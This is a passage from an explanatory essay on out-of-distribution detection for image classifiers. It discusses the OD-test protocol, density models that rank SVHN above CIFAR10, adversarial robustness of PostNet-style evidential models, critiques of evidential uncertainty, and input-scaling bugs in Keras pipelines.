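3. A third dataset supplies the foreign images for the final test.

They repeat this with many combinations of datasets. The final pool is half ID and half foreign, and the score is the share of images the detector correctly accepts or rejects, so chance is 50%.

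To show why the third dataset matters, they trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate the first two. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two, but its accuracy fell to an average of 68% when the foreign images came from the third. The classifier had learned what distinguished one foreign dataset, which is of limited use for detecting others.

The protocol also reveals a problem with choosing a threshold, which AUC-PR and AUROC can't show because they don't depend on one. Suppose a detector gives every ID image a certainty between 5 and 10, every unscaled foreign image 0, and every scaled foreign image between 3 and 4. Its AUC-PR is 100 on both foreign sets. A tester who has only the unscaled images might set the threshold at 2, which separates them perfectly from the ID images, but the detector would then accept every scaled foreign image. Setting a useful threshold therefore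 requires harder examples or a rule based on ID images alone, even when the detector ranks both foreign sets perfectly.

In Shafaei and colleagues' experiments, good results on MNIST were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. They ran 308 experiments per method, and no method averaged 80% accuracy on the larger images. Simple methods did surprisingly well on the smaller ones. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, was nearly perfect on MNIST when they rejected images with a large reconstruction error, but its accuracy dropped quickly on more complex datasets. Comparing an image with its nearest neighbour in the training set worked about as well as the other methods on small images but was close to chance on large, varied ones.

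The methods also ranked differently than in other studies. Dropout had higher average accuracy than an ensemble, whereas ensembles did better in both PostNet papers' SVHN tests. Shafaei and colleagues suggest that training the ensemble adversarially may have lowered its accuracy. The results date from 2018, but the case for a third dataset doesn't depend on which methods were best then.

### When foreign images look more likely than familiar ones

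The best-known reversal concerns models that estimate the density of whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models, including the normalising flow Glow, on CIFAR10 and found that they assigned higher density to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR10's test images. Shafaei and colleagues had found a similar problem with PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. Its accuracy in the OD-test was below chance in some settings.

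Part of the explanation is that SVHN images vary less than CIFAR10 photographs. A simple model shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the model has learned this density exactly. The values in SVHN images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-density of a value $x$ is

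$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

The average of $x^2$ is 1 for CIFAR10 and 0.25 for SVHN, so the log-density of an SVHN value is 0.375 higher on average, which adds up to 1,152 over the whole image. The model therefore gives almost every SVHN image a higher density than every CIFAR10 image, even though its density for CIFAR10 is exactly right.

Multiplying the house-number images by 255 raises their standard deviation to 127.5 and the average of $x^2$ to about 16,256. Their log-density is then about 8,100 per value lower than that of the photographs. This model would score 100 on unscaled SVHN and the minimum on scaled SVHN.

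PostNet and NatPN avoid this failure by estimating the density of a few learned features, and their SVHN scores, in the seventies, are well above chance. But the example proves that a method can detect unscaled images perfectly and still get the worst possible score on the same images at the normal scale.

### Small deliberate changes

None of the tests described so far used inputs designed to fool the detector. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested PostNet and three other kinds of Dirichlet-based model on inputs with small changes meant to fool it. They used the model itself to compute these changes, searching near the original image for the change that most affects the model's output.

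They limited the norm of each change to a radius between 0.1 and 4. For a colour image with values in [0, 1], changing each of its 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a norm of about 0.55, and the change would be hard to see. The unscaled test moves images by thousands of units, so these attacks test far smaller shifts.

They used two kinds of attack. A label attack tries to change the predicted class, and an uncertainty attack tries to make foreign images look familiar or familiar images look foreign. None of the models was robust to either kind:

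- High certainty stopped being a reliable sign of a correct label, even though the label attacks didn't target certainty.
- Uncertainty mostly failed to reveal the altered images. In one example, a photograph of a frog was classified as a deer or a bird after small changes, with about as much evidence as before or more.
- Uncertainty attacks weakened the separation between ID and foreign images.

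PostNet and the distilled ensemble detected altered images better when the attack took a single step than when it searched repeatedly, so this is another case where success on an easy test didn't carry over to a harder one.

A small change to an image can move its features to a dense region belonging to another class, where PostNet is supposed to be confident. Having low density far from the training data doesn't prevent this. Theorem 1 in the NatPN paper is about inputs that move towards infinity, so it doesn't apply to these nearby images.

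Whether a detector should flag such images at all is debatable. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that if a change doesn't alter an image's meaning, the model should ideally keep the correct label and its confidence, which would make flagging the image only second best.

### Do evidential models measure epistemic uncertainty?

The disagreement about Dirichlet-based models, often called evidential models, concerns how they are trained as well as how they score. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that minimising a loss on labelled examples gives a model no proper incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty.

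PostNet's loss illustrates the problem. Suppose there are two classes, each with a true probability of 50%. Without the entropy term, the average loss depends on the evidence as follows.

| Parameters | Average loss |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0000 |
| (100, 100) | 0.6957 |
| (1,000, 1,000) | 0.6934 |
| Limit of infinite evidence | 0.6931 |

Without the entropy term, more evidence always lowers the loss, however few examples the model has seen. The entropy term limits the evidence to a level that depends on the term's weight $\lambda$. For a clear image, that level is about $1/\lambda$, or 100,000 counts, whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. Real epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the data grows, just as one should be much surer of a coin's bias after a thousand flips than after ten.

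PostNet's certainty budget, which equals the number of training images per class, doesn't solve this problem. It limits only the total over the feature space, so the encoder can still raise the density by packing the images closer together. With six features and a Gaussian density, a class of 4,200 images reaches 100,000 counts at its centre if its standard deviation is about 0.24 in every direction. With 90% fewer images (420), a standard deviation about a third smaller (0.16) gives the same count.

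*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens et al., 2024) compared the distributions learned by evidential models with a reference obtained by training the same kind of model repeatedly on different samples of data. The spread of the reference measures how much predictions depend on the particular sample, which is a natural meaning of epistemic uncertainty. The paper found that evidential models don't reproduce this spread in general, and that the strength of the regularisation largely determines the spread they output.

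The same year, Shen, Ryu and colleagues showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty of many evidential models doesn't vanish even with unlimited data, because training pulls the evidence towards a fixed target. They explained good results on out-of-distribution images by treating the models as energy-based detectors, which assign each input a score without measuring how much a prediction depends on the data.

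This also suggests the best defence of these models, which is that sending unfamiliar images to a human requires only a good ranking of the images. Total evidence of 100,000 can be useful for this even if it doesn't count anything. NatPN's behaviour far from the data is a property of its density, so it holds whatever loss is used in training. But this defence only supports calling the models detectors, not reading total evidence as an amount of knowledge. Every test in this comparison of scaled and unscaled images measures only the ranking.

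Evidential models without a density have a mixed record as detectors. In Ray's comparison, the evidential network beat the ordinary network's top probability on noise but did worse on SVHN and the filtered CIFAR100 images. Its classification accuracy was also lower (82.0% versus 87.1%), which may explain some of the difference.

One later proposal, by Shen, Ryu and colleagues, addresses the criticism by training several networks on resampled data and then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This restores a source of epistemic uncertainty that the loss alone lacks, but it requires training more networks. The method resembles the distilled ensemble, which reproduced its teachers' spread on ordinary images but failed on unscaled ones, so modelling uncertainty better near the training data may not help far from it.

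Toure and Stephens avoid the Dirichlet distribution because it makes a strong assumption about the shape of the uncertainty. For example, half of the plausible models might give a class a probability of 20% and the other half 80%, and no Dirichlet distribution can peak at both values. Toure and Stephens instead sample network weights and split the resulting epistemic uncertainty into one part per class. A doctor could then see whether the uncertainty concerns a harmless condition or a dangerous one.

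Manchingal's network assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. It can assign belief to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two, which leaves a range of possible probabilities for each. The width of that range is the network's measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the network has to learn this width from ordinary labels, so the question Bengs and colleagues raised applies to it too.

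### Do detectors solve the wrong problem?

Li, Lu and colleagues make a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier learns to tell its known classes apart, which doesn't require learning what makes an image belong to the training distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs might confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates the two classes.

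They criticise two common kinds of score. Methods based on predictive uncertainty flag ambiguous images as foreign, so they may flag a scrawl that could be a 0 or a 6 even though it is an ordinary MNIST digit. Methods based on features flag images that are far from the training data, but a rare view of a known object can be far from that data and a new object can be close to it. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on outliers don't remove this mismatch.

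PostNet's epistemic score handles the scrawled digit better than a softmax does, because an image with strong evidence for two classes still has high total evidence. The second criticism still applies to PostNet, and feature collapse is an example of that problem.

Charpentier and colleagues accept a version of this limit in the NatPN paper. They write that NatPN detects foreign inputs only with respect to its task. In their example, a shape classifier misses a change of colour. They consider this task-based definition of out-of-distribution data reasonable in practice.

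Whether it is reasonable to miss a difference depends on what the alarm is for. If a machine sorts boxes by shape, a new box colour doesn't affect the answer, and an alarm would waste someone's time. But if the colour has changed because the camera is failing, the operator would want to know even while the labels are still correct. A fruit classifier that has learned only shape will label a new apple-shaped fruit "apple" with high confidence. Here the missed difference matters, but the classifier could not have learned that from its training.

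The unscaled test can't reveal this limit, because even an encoder that ignores colour usually produces abnormally large features for unscaled images.

### What are easy tests good for?

An easy test can still reveal a serious fault. In the 2020 experiments, several methods were more certain about almost every unscaled image than about real digits. This matters to a developer who relies on one of them to catch strange inputs, and harder tests might not show it. For example, the distilled ensemble scored respectably on SVHN but failed almost completely on the unscaled images.

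The test also needs no new data or training, since anyone with a scaled foreign dataset can produce the unscaled version by leaving out one division. A low score is easy to interpret because the expected result is so clear, whereas a score of 80 on similar classes could reflect a weak method or a foreign set that overlaps with the known classes.

The fault that unscaled test images imitate can easily occur in practice. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, includes ready-made image classifiers with different input conventions. Its EfficientNet models take pixel values from 0 to 255 and rescale them internally. MobileNetV2 needs values between −1 and 1, so the programmer must first call a separate function to convert them. Someone who replaces EfficientNet with MobileNetV2 and changes nothing else will feed it values up to 255. The program will run without an error message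 because the images have the right shape. Someone who makes the opposite switch and leaves the rescaling step in will give EfficientNet nearly black images.

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a related fault in a working product. The Google Play team compared its training data directly with the data the live system received, without using an uncertainty score, and found that some features present in one were always missing from the other. Fixing this raised the rate of app installations on the store's main page by 2%. The fault involved missing values instead of unscaled ones, but it also came from a difference between the data pipelines for training and use.
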